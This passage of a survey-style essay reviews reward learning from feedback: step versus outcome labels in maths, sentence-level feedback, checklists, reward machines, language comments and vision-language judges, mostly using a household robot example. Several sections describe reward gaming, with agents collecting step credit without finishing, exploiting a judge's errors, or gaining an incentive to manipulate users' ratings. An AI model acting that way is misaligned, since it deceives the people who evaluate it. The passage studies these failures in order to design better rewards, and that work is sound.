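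The product also falls as instructions get longer. Five parts that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.77, and twenty have a product of 0.36, while the minimum stays at 0.95. The sum weights every part equally, so a robot that wipes the table but leaves the stove on gets the same score as one that turns the stove off but doesn't wipe the table.

### Step labels in mathematics

The best evidence on step labels comes from language models that solve mathematics problems. Their written solutions divide naturally into steps, and a program can check the final answer.

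In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to measure how often a model got the final answer wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one such solution, a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", but the final total is correct.

Annotators at DeepMind saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and identified the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct and the rest incorrect. They removed about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. An annotator gave only one answer to label a whole solution, so the number of human judgements was much closer to 1,560.

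They trained one reward model to predict these step labels and another to predict whether the final answer would be right. They then used each model to help choose among 96 solutions to every test problem.

| Method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, no reward model | 23.5% | 19.8% |
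| Imitate human solutions, choose with the outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitate human solutions, choose with the step model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training directly on final answers gave almost as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, and needed only a few characters of human-written text per problem. But the reasoning behind those answers contained far more wrong steps. The step and outcome reward models differed little, and the figures for wrong steps are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The step model also started from the outcome model's weights, so the experiment shows what a few step labels add to many outcome labels, but doesn't compare the two kinds of label separately.

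The outcome model seems to have learned to judge steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this may apply only to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. A robot that skips the rinse can still put the cup on the shelf, so an outcome model given only the final scene has no evidence of the missed step.

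Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked steps written by a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

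The full collection contained 1,085,590 labels. The researchers set aside about a quarter of them, either as quality checks or because a labeller couldn't finish the task. Candidate labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before they could do most of the labelling. The paper doesn't report hours or pay, but if each label took ten seconds, the full collection would have taken about 3,000 hours.

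Early on, labellers judged several alternatives for each step, which was slow and repetitive. The researchers then had them label complete solutions step by step, stopping at the first step they marked negative. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

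Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the step model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome model for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the step model, and a program had labelled them by checking the answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with smaller models, giving the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels produced better results at every amount of data. In this test, however, the large step model replaced the human labellers, because collecting labels from people again would have cost too much. In the same setup, choosing convincing wrong solutions appeared to make each label about 2.6 times as useful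 as choosing solutions at random.

The researchers think the two studies agree, since in their controlled test a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. Neither study held the cost of human labelling constant. In mathematics, only step labels cost money, so a fair test would compare them with the extra automatically checked solutions a developer could generate for the same amount. For most household tasks, a person has to supply both kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues point out that when an answer can't be checked easily, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, so both kinds of label take similar work.

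The rule for combining step scores made little difference. Multiplying the scores gave 78.2% and taking the lowest gave 77.6%. When the researchers counted neutral steps as negative, the order reversed, with 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum. These figures come from choosing among many attempts at one problem, where the best attempts score well under either rule, so they don't show which rule would be best for training an agent.

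### What later work has changed

Many later projects no longer pay people to label steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method in which a language model finishes the solution many times from each step, and the share of right answers becomes that step's label. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The method requires an automatic check of the answer and a way to restart from any step. Restarting is trivial for text but hard for a robot in a kitchen, because someone would have to put a half-rinsed cup back in its gripper for each of the eight attempts.

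Step labels can also come from formal verification tools, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a checker for biological protocols, says that a suitably designed model trained only on outcome labels can also provide step rewards. Language models can judge steps too.

Results since 2023 also weaken the case that step models work well outside their training data. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies step labels to models that look up documents, notes that research still focuses mainly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

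### Marking the faults in a long answer

The steps of an ordinary written answer are its sentences. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether judging each sentence separately helps.

Their first experiment changed only how often the model received a reward. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an existing classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version gave a single reward at the end. The other rewarded every sentence by how much it lowered the score, so if the toxicity of the text so far rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the new sentence received −0.5. Over a whole text, the two versions give the same total reward apart from a constant. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs per prompt fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. The researchers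 tuned the two versions separately, so some of the gap may come from the settings, but both versions used the same classifier and nobody supplied new labels.

In the second experiment, human workers read a model's answer to a factual question, together with source passages, and marked irrelevant or repetitive parts, wrong or unsupported facts, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The model for irrelevance and repetition scored parts of sentences, the model for factual errors scored whole sentences, and the model for missing information scored the whole answer. The total reward is a weighted sum of the three, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively.

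Suppose an answer has two short sentences. Both are relevant, but the second contains a false claim, and the completeness model scores the answer 0.2. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance plus 0.5 for accuracy, or 0.8. The second gets 0.3 for relevance minus 0.5 for the false claim, or −0.2. Completeness adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 at the end, for a total of 0.66. A reward model trained on preferences would give the whole answer one score, so the learning algorithm would get no direct signal about which sentence contains the false claim.

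Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They agreed on whether a part was irrelevant in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether the answer was complete in 85%. They rarely marked exactly the same words, so the researchers converted the marks into labels for whole sentences or parts of them. Since 75% of answers were incomplete, two workers who guessed at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time by chance.

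The same workers also compared answers in pairs. Wu and colleagues say, without giving a percentage, that the workers agreed less on these comparisons than on any of the specific faults. They attribute this to the faults being defined more concretely. The reward models show a similar difference. The completeness model predicted the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences.

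For each question, a worker either marked up and corrected one answer or compared all six pairs among four answers. Both tasks took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so the researchers conclude that detailed feedback is no more expensive than comparison. Per answer, however, detailed marking took about four times as long. At six minutes each, marking the 3,353 answers used for training and development took about 335 hours.

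The model trained on detailed feedback clearly made fewer errors of all three kinds than the one trained on preferences. When judges compared overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred its answer on 61 (30.5%) and the other model's on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Detailed feedback may have improved overall quality a little, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

The experiment also showed that the separate rewards a designer adds up can conflict. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied long stretches of the source passages to make its answers complete. Even a moderate change in the weight on relevance made answers noticeably shorter or longer. The designer who sets these weights decides once, for everybody, how much completeness matters, whereas in a comparison each judge makes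 that decision.

### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist, or rubric, splits a request into requirements that a judge can check separately. It suits work whose parts have no fixed order, such as a research report. An expert usually has to write or approve the requirements, because a wrong or missing one affects every run scored with the checklist.

The best-documented benefit of judging steps is that raters agree more. Raters were nearly unanimous on the pass-or-fail checks in *MKA*, while experts who compared whole research reports disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. But *MKA* deliberately used requirements with objective answers, so using a checklist on a given task would improve agreement by less than this difference suggests.

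At 30 seconds per check, the two people who grade a *DRBench Pro* report would together need more than five hours. Judges who compare two reports have to read both, but they give only one answer.

A checklist is worth writing when many runs share an instruction. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write ten requirements, and a judge needs ten seconds to check a run against each one. Writing the checklist and judging a single run then takes about 32 minutes, but over 100 runs the average time falls to about two minutes per run. That works for a benchmark with fixed tasks, or for an agent that practises the same task repeatedly. The owner of a household robot gives most multi-step instructions only once, so nobody will spend half an hour writing a checklist for each.

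One answer is to have a model write the checklist. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses experts' comparisons of whole reports to teach the system which requirements to check. This means people are again reading and comparing long outputs.

### Teaching and rewarding an agent part by part

A robot's owner can also teach the parts of a task before the whole. In the Brown University doctoral thesis *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, Wang (2020) argues that complex tasks can be hard to learn directly from evaluative feedback, but that people without expertise can divide them into simpler units and teach those. The thesis builds on the virtual-dog experiment and COACH.

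The method describes tasks in a temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until". In one example, the robot must keep returning to the table and then going to the fridge. A formula can also include a constraint, such as staying away from the table until the robot has reached the charger. Training has four stages, each based on a template, and builds up from simple formulas to the full one. The trainer's marks only have to show which simple formula is meant at each stage. Unlike someone judging whole runs, though, the trainer must also plan the lesson.

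Li and colleagues leave out the lessons and calculate the reward from labelled properties of the world. Their reward machine gives a reward only at the end of the task, which a robot is unlikely to reach by chance, so the system also estimates how close the robot is to making each property true or false. Five properties require ten learned functions, which the system can use to estimate progress towards any of the roughly 4.3 billion different logical conditions on those properties.

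It does so with rules much like those for combining step scores. If two properties must hold together, it takes the lower of the two estimates, and if either will do, it takes the higher. To value the whole instruction, it then computes

value = (closeness to completing the current part) × (reward for that part + γ × value of the parts that remain)

Suppose the agent has to reach a red triangle and then a green object. It estimates 0.8 for reaching something red and 0.5 for reaching a triangle, so its estimate for a red triangle is the lower of the two, 0.5. If the remaining step has a value of 0.9 and γ is 0.99, the total value is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.45. When the agent gets closer to a triangle and that estimate rises to 0.8, the value rises to 0.71. The system adds changes in this value to the reward as potential shaping, so the agent can't gain extra reward by walking back and forth.

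Without these estimates, agents scored zero on all three simulated robotics tasks, whether they received only the reward machine's own rewards or also an extra reward based only on which part of the task they had reached. A robot that has never lifted a box never receives a bonus for lifting one, so it needs a signal that it is getting closer. With the full method, a robot learned to pick up three boxes in a set order, although no run in its training data involved touching more than one. On a task of finding and lifting a green box, the average return was 0.61 out of a possible 1.

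A hand-written program labelled every state. Li and colleagues mention human annotation but didn't test it, so their results show that labels for parts can be reused in new instructions, but not what those labels would cost if people supplied them. Defining the parts also takes work. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call writing a reward machine and its detectors by hand a potentially "daunting task". They show how to infer the machine from recorded behaviour instead, though so far only in grid worlds.

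Reward models for real robots usually work from video. A stage-aware model estimates which part of the task the robot is doing and how far it has got. Suppose the robot finishes rinsing after 30 seconds in one 90-second run and after 60 seconds in another. Its progress at that point would be 33% and 67% if measured by elapsed time, but 40% in both runs if measured by labels for the five parts.

*SARM* (2025) predicts progress on long manipulation tasks frame by frame, as a continuous curve. It criticises two earlier stage-based methods, DrS for needing the full simulator state and a separate network for each stage, and REDS for giving a reward that rises in steps and for struggling when runs progress at different speeds.

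Stage labels save less work if every new task needs its own. According to *SARM2* (2026), models built for one task are accurate but require annotation for each task, while general vision-language models are too coarse to follow a long task. *SARM2* replaces task-specific stages with 22 action primitives that different tasks can share. If rinsing a cup and filling a kettle share a few primitives, annotations from one can help with the other. Li and colleagues make the same assumption about sharing, but with logical properties instead of types of movement.

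### Where decomposition goes wrong

A task can fail even when every step is labelled a success. The robot may rinse and dry the cup correctly, then set it down in a puddle on the shelf. Each step is labelled "success", but the cup ends up wet. The formulas of Li and colleagues can produce the same kind of error. If a red circle and a green triangle are both close by, the estimates for "red" and "triangle" are both high, even if the only red triangle is on the far side of the grid.

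An early mistake also makes later steps hard to label. If the robot never rinses the cup, it isn't clear whether drying it counts as a success. The two mathematics studies settled this by convention. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, while Uesato and colleagues counted every later step as incorrect, even those that followed correctly from the wrong number. Both conventions are workable, but neither gives credit for good steps after a mistake, and a long robot run may contain many of them.

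A checklist of events doesn't check their order unless someone adds that requirement, so a robot that closes the cupboard too early and has to open it again for the cup still gets full marks. An instruction with five parts has ten pairs of parts, and the owner cares about the order of only some pairs. A reward machine can express exactly those constraints. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent that had to visit six objects in the right order of colours scored 0.94 out of 1. But the person who writes the machine has to know which constraints matter, and "rinse it, dry it" doesn't specify whether the robot may close the cupboard in between.

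Labellers may also reject a good route because they expected a different one. A robot that puts the cup through the dishwasher has skipped "rinse" and "dry" but still delivered what the owner wanted. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Uesato and colleagues provided a worked solution, but asked only whether the model's step was wrong or made the right answer unreachable without undoing it. Judging whether the answer is still reachable allows for unusual routes, but it requires knowing what can still happen later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that, for agents, the correctness of a single action is often unclear until the outcome is known.

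Judging steps therefore takes more understanding than judging results. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where anyone can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but only an expert can say whether one placement was a good idea. They also see an advantage in relying on human understanding, because if people reward actions without regard to their results, an agent has no incentive to manipulate its users into giving better ratings later.

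Finally, an agent can collect credit for steps without finishing the task. In the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' project, labellers extended solutions one acceptable step at a time, and often produced long series of reasonable statements that made no progress. Giving a robot a reward of 1 for every acceptable step creates a positive circuit like those in Knox and Stone's maze, because the robot gets more reward by adjusting its grip forever than by finishing the cup instruction. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a learned step model can also exploit systematic errors in its scores without reasoning any better.

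Rewarding each part only once stops the endless adjusting. However, the robot then gets 4 out of 5 for a run that leaves the cupboard open, and it may learn to stop there if the last part is difficult or slow. The designer can prevent this by adding a large bonus for a complete run, but someone then has to judge whether the run was complete.

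## Replacing or enriching the human label

A choice between two runs records very little of what a person notices while watching them. Some researchers have looked for questions and interfaces that record more from each minute of viewing. Others have a language model judge instead, or train the reward model on examples that need no judging.

### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets a person judge many clips at once. It sorts clips by similarity and displays them as a circular chart, with single clips on the inside and groups of similar clips further out. The person clicks on two groups, watches their clips, moves any that don't fit, and says which group is better.

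The system turns this answer into ordinary preferences between clips. If one group has five clips and the other has three, it stores five pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. Storing all fifteen possible pairs would require no extra labelling, but agents trained that way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who work with reinforcement learning trained the simulated robot Hopper, giving feedback for 21 minutes with groups and 21 minutes with single pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs. The agents earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and the agent trained with groups did better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant,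 because so few people took part.

The 86.7% figure counts stored pairs, which overstates the gain in information. Someone who accepts two suggested groups and picks the better one makes a single choice, which provides at most one bit of information no matter how many pairs the system derives from it. They provide more information if they also move clips between groups or decide which groups to compare.

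Simulations by the same researchers support this. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the system produced worse agents than single pairs did. Groups chosen by the simulated judge produced slightly, but not significantly, better agents than pairs. That judge chose its groups by looking at the true returns, which a real person can't do. The paper's headline improvement of 69.34% also comes from this simulated judge, without that limit on preferences.

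Participants liked having control but found the interface harder to use, and the person who trained the best agent said pairs were less mentally demanding. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round. Short clips of a hopping robot suit this method because a viewer can take in several at a glance. Eight 90-second runs of the cup robot are 12 minutes of video, and a viewer who plays them all at once could easily miss the one where the robot skips the sink.

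### Asking which pair is easier to judge

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use what they call a distinguishability query. They show the judge two pairs of runs and ask which pair is easier to compare. The judge then gives a preference for that pair only.

Suppose the robot shelves a clean cup in run A and breaks the cup in run B, while runs C and D both end with the cup on the counter. The judge says that A and B are easier to compare, which suggests that

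|R(A) − R(B)| > |R(C) − R(D)|

A distinguishability query therefore gives some information about the size of the reward gap, which an ordinary choice leaves out. It also spares the judge the near-ties that slowed people down in the Cheetah experiment.

The judge has to look at four runs to give two answers, which together carry at most two bits. Two ordinary comparisons of the same runs could carry as much. Any saving must therefore come from answers that are quicker, more accurate or more useful to the reward model. Feng and colleagues expect the query to reduce mental effort, and report that their experiments show potential for faster learning.

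When instructions are long, a pair of runs can be hard to judge for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap between them. Suppose one run wipes the table and closes the drawer while the other turns off the stove. A judge may hesitate because the runs differ in several ways, even though the owner cares a great deal about the stove. The query would then record a small gap when the true gap is large.

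### Telling the robot what to change

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained reward models on comments such as "move farther from the stove". A person watches one run and types one comment.

To use the comments, the researchers trained two networks, one that turns a run into a list of numbers φ and one that turns a comment into a list ψ. The training data consists of pairs of runs, A and B, with a sentence describing how B differs from A. The loss is

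loss = −ln σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where σ is the logistic function and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training makes the list for "move farther from the stove" point from runs near the stove towards runs that keep their distance.

Adding ψ to the φ of the run the person watched gives the φ of an imaginary, improved run. The system treats the comment as a Bradley–Terry preference for the imaginary run over the real one. It also assumes that the person mentioned the most useful change. Someone who asked for more distance could have asked for more speed, so the system adds a preference for the imaginary run with more distance over an imaginary faster one.

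Suppose the current reward model gives the real run a score of 1.0, the more distant run 1.5 and the faster run 1.3. The preference for the more distant run over the real one then has a predicted probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The preference for the more distant run over the faster one has a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.60. Both losses fall if the model raises its score for keeping away from the stove. One comment on one run therefore gives the model several comparisons to learn from, though the extra ones rest on an assumption about why the person chose those words.

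Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. They answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with comparisons. Their survey ratings were 23.9% higher on average for comments. Each query answered with a comment took 11.3% less time, even including the typing, because they watched one run instead of two. Nine of the ten called comments time-efficient, while one said this of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments.

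The time savings don't include the preparation. Before anyone typed a comment, the researchers had recorded 321 runs of this task and matched them with 496 sentences, using hand-made measures of speed, distance from the pan and success. A language model had helped to vary the wording. The robot can only use comments about objects that appear in this data, so it couldn't use a comment about the sink. A home robot given a new task every day would need much broader preparation.

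A later version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also lets the system choose which run to show. It picks runs where it can't predict the person's comment but estimates that the person will know what to say. A run in which the robot passes over the pan at high speed may be a poor choice, because the person could equally well complain about the path or the speed. Choosing runs this way raised people's ratings by another 8.31% on average compared with showing runs at random.

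### Turning written criticism into labels for steps

A comment can also identify which part of a run was bad. An earlier method by Sumers et al. (2021) loses this information because it updates the reward using a single score for how positive or negative the whole comment is. A comment such as "the start is good, but the end is bad" therefore scores close to neutral.

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) gives a human's comment to a language model, along with a record of the run and the positions of nearby landmarks. The language model lists states and labels each one good or bad, and the reward model learns from these labels. The comments replace preferences rather than supplement them.

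The researchers recruited 26 people to teach an agent to follow a ten-step path that only the people could see, through a grid with furniture in it. The agent received four pieces of feedback in each experiment, and the researchers then checked whether it followed the whole path exactly.

| Feedback | Agents that followed the path exactly |
|---|---|
| Choices between two runs | 0% |
| Sentiment of a written comment | 0% |
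| Written comments, no guidance on wording | 0% |
| Written comments, with guidance on wording | 25.5% |
| A correct label for every state visited | 25.0% |

People needed guidance because they naturally wrote things the language model couldn't use. One participant told the agent to "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but neither the agent nor the language model had any information about the path or the star. The guidance was to describe steps and places, such as "go above the clock", and not to refer to earlier attempts.

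After a single comment, agents taught with guidance did better than those that received a correct label for every state they had visited. With guidance, a person can point the agent to a good place it has never been, while labels only mark where it went right or wrong. By the fourth round, the correct labels had reduced the average error more than guidance had.

Even with guidance, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of those derived from choices. The participants knew the right path, so many of these errors must have come from wording or interpreting the comments. The experiment also matched the methods by number of rounds, not by time, and writing a useful criticism probably takes longer than choosing between two paths on a grid.

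Written explanations did not help in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but there the reward model had to learn to write them itself. Here, a separate language model converts the text into labels before training starts.

*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) suggests that much of the advantage of written feedback comes from pointing at particular moments, and a sentence may simply be the easiest way to do that. The study trained agents by imitation on tasks with several parts, using runs that included mistakes. Some agents received written feedback on the mistakes, and others received numerical rewards about equally often. Both groups performed about the same. A program generated all the feedback by fixed rules, so the study can't show which kind of feedback people give more accurately.

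### Learning from finished examples

The reward model of Bahdanau and colleagues learns from finished tasks instead of judgements. In their method, Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples (AGILE), it outputs D(s, c), the estimated probability that state s fulfils instruction c. The loss sets an expert's finished state against one that the agent reached:

loss = −ln D(finished state, c) − ln(1 − D(agent's state, c))

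If the model gives 0.8 to a finished L of red blocks and 0.3 to the agent's scattered blocks, the loss is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. As the agent's arrangements begin to resemble an L, the model has to learn finer differences to tell them from the real examples.

Agents trained with AGILE learned faster and performed better than agents trained with the environment's reward. They did about as well as agents that received the true reward and were also trained to predict it. But once an AGILE agent starts to succeed, its correct states are labelled as failures in the reward model's training data. A designer can reduce this problem by leaving out the agent's states that the model scores highest, though this risks also leaving out failures that the model wrongly scores as successes.

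People still have to supply enough examples of finished tasks to cover the instructions that the agent will receive. This is easy for arrangements of blocks that a program can draw, but for a household robot, someone would have to wash and shelve real cups in front of a camera.

### Copying a language model's verdicts

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge an agent's steps, then trained a much smaller model to imitate its judgments. A typical task is to put a clean slice of lettuce in the refrigerator, which requires the agent to find, slice, wash and put away the lettuce.

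Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instruction and a description in words of 20 consecutive steps. They had it judge whether the agent was on the right track and, if so, list the helpful steps. They used these answers to train a 770-million-parameter feedback model, which could then judge any number of further steps cheaply. The agent learned by imitating its own steps that the feedback model approved. The researchers didn't use the verdicts as rewards for reinforcement learning, but they suggest this for future work.

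They tested the method on household tasks in a text version of a simulated kitchen, on simulated science experiments, and on navigation through street photographs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in environments not used in training.

| Training method | Kitchen | Science | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Also imitate actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
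| Also imitate steps approved by the feedback model | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, plus one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

GPT-4 wrote the same amount of text for the second and third methods, so the text was more useful as verdicts than as choices of action. On its own and without training, GPT-4 completed only 3.0% of the kitchen tasks. A model can therefore give useful feedback on a task it performs badly.

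Most of the improvement came from practice in the test environments, where nobody provided demonstrations or further labels. People provided the original demonstrations, and the researchers had to design a procedure for putting each street photograph's scene into words.

The accuracy of the feedback is less clear. The small model's F1 score against GPT-4's verdicts was 93.2 in the kitchen, 83.7 in science and 43.9 in the streets. F1 accounts for both missed steps and false approvals, and 100 is perfect. These scores measure how closely the small model copied GPT-4, not whether GPT-4 was right. If GPT-4 judged 90% of steps correctly and the small model copied 90% of its yes-or-no verdicts, with independent errors, the small model would be right 82% of the time. The researchers also built a version that gives reasons for its approvals, so that people can check the approvals before the agent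 learns from them.

### Letting a model compare pictures

Vision-language models can judge images directly, so nobody has to describe the scene. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) replaces the human labeller in the 2017 method with one of these models. The model receives two still images from the agent's behaviour and a description of the goal, and writes an analysis of how well each image achieves the goal. A second query turns this analysis into a preference, and the reward model learns from the preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

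*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same procedure to existing recordings. The vision-language model labels a sample of image pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels scores every step in the dataset. The method discards pairs with no discernible difference, so it needs recordings in which progress is visible.

A vision-language model can also rank several images in one query. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, to rank three, four or five images by progress. They trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. For the order A, B, C, the probability is

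P = [exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B) + exp R(C))] × [exp R(B) / (exp R(B) + exp R(C))]

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. For two images, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. A ranking of five images can carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with one bit for a pair.

The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Each method received feedback on up to four pairs or lists per round, and the table gives average success rates over five training runs.

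| Training signal | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, analysed first (*RL-VLM-F*) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Lists of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of five, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| The simulator's true reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Longer lists did not reliably help. Results varied widely between training runs, and after correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant difference between using a whole ranking and splitting it into pairs. On the button task, lists of five did worse than lists of four with either method, perhaps because larger sets contain more images that look nearly the same.

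Agents trained on the model's judgements did about as well on the drawer task as agents trained on the true reward, but far worse on the other two tasks. The researchers had also made judging easier by trying several camera positions, making the robot arm transparent so that it wouldn't hide the object, and choosing tasks whose completion shows clearly in a picture. The vision-language models they tried were sensitive to changes of view and did poorly on grasping. With a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the robot never succeeded on the reaching task they tested.

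A judge that compares final images also can't check whether the robot rinsed the cup. It would need the video, or a series of images that includes the rinsing.

### Whether model judges should compare or score

Katkuri and colleagues report that agents trained with *RL-VLM-F*'s comparisons did better on every task tested than agents trained on a vision-language model's direct scores. This favours comparisons over scores, at least for still images of short tasks. Part of the reason may be that a model scoring one image in isolation, like a human rater, needs a consistent standard.

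That result may not hold for long behaviour. To compare two runs of 100 steps, a judge has to read 200 steps and keep track of which run did what. A model that checks one run against an instruction has half as much to read and can check one requirement at a time. *ResearchRubrics* found that yes-or-no checks worked fairly well for long written work, but it covered finished documents rather than records of behaviour, and it didn't test comparisons between documents.

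For robots, the tests by Liang and colleagues support using a model's scores to pick the best of several finished attempts, but they also give reason for caution about using those scores to reward every step. Whether the judge compares attempts or scores them may matter less than whether the camera captures the decisive moment.

Models can also give contradictory answers when the form of the question changes, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Current models are far stronger and may be more consistent, but anyone using a model judge can check this with the same test, without paying for human labels. The test reveals inconsistency but misses errors that the model makes in both forms.

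### Small error rates and rare successes

Even when a model judge has a low error rate, many of the runs it approves can be failures if the robot rarely completes long instructions. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones. If the robot completes 33% of its five-step runs, about 82% of the runs the judge approves are real successes. If it completes 11% of its ten-step runs, that share falls to about 53%, because there are fewer successes to approve and more failures to approve by mistake.

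Asking the same model again may not help, because a model that mistakes a dry cup for a rinsed one will probably do so every time. Using several different models is better. The analysis by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggests that keeping only the labels most models agree on would remove many wrong ones, but this would not remove mistakes that the models share.

Such mistakes become more common as the agent trains, because it learns to repeat any behaviour that wrongly earns a reward. Fresh labels stopped this on Atari. But if a model judge can't detect that the tap is off, it will approve the dry rinse in every round, and more of its labels won't correct the problem.

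### The labels needed to check a judge

Measuring a judge's accuracy takes human labels. Suppose a project expects its judge to be right about 80% of the time and wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 runs

Checking the model judge takes 193 hours at 47 minutes per run, the time Sun and colleagues needed for carefully checked labels. If a project needs labels for 100,000 runs, using the judge saves more than 99% of the human labelling time. If it needs only 500, checking the judge takes about half as long as having people label every run.

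The saving is also small when the behaviour is easy to judge. In the robot-arm study, one training run used 728 pairwise comparisons. A person could answer them in about an hour at about five seconds each, the time people needed for short clips in 2017. Finding camera positions and tasks that suited the vision-language model could well take longer, although the setup can then serve many training runs.

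A check also goes out of date, because it measures the judge's accuracy on the sampled behaviour, and a later policy may behave differently or have found a weakness in the judge. Repeating the check in each of ten rounds would take about 1,900 hours. Projects can reduce this by checking mainly the runs the judge approves, since false approvals are the errors an agent learns to exploit, but they learn little about the successes the judge rejects.

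Some systems combine human and model labels from the start. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model labels the sampled pairs, and people add their own preferences up to a fixed maximum. This reduces the number of pairs people have to judge, but someone still has to decide what a rinsed cup looks like and check whether the model's labels match that decision.
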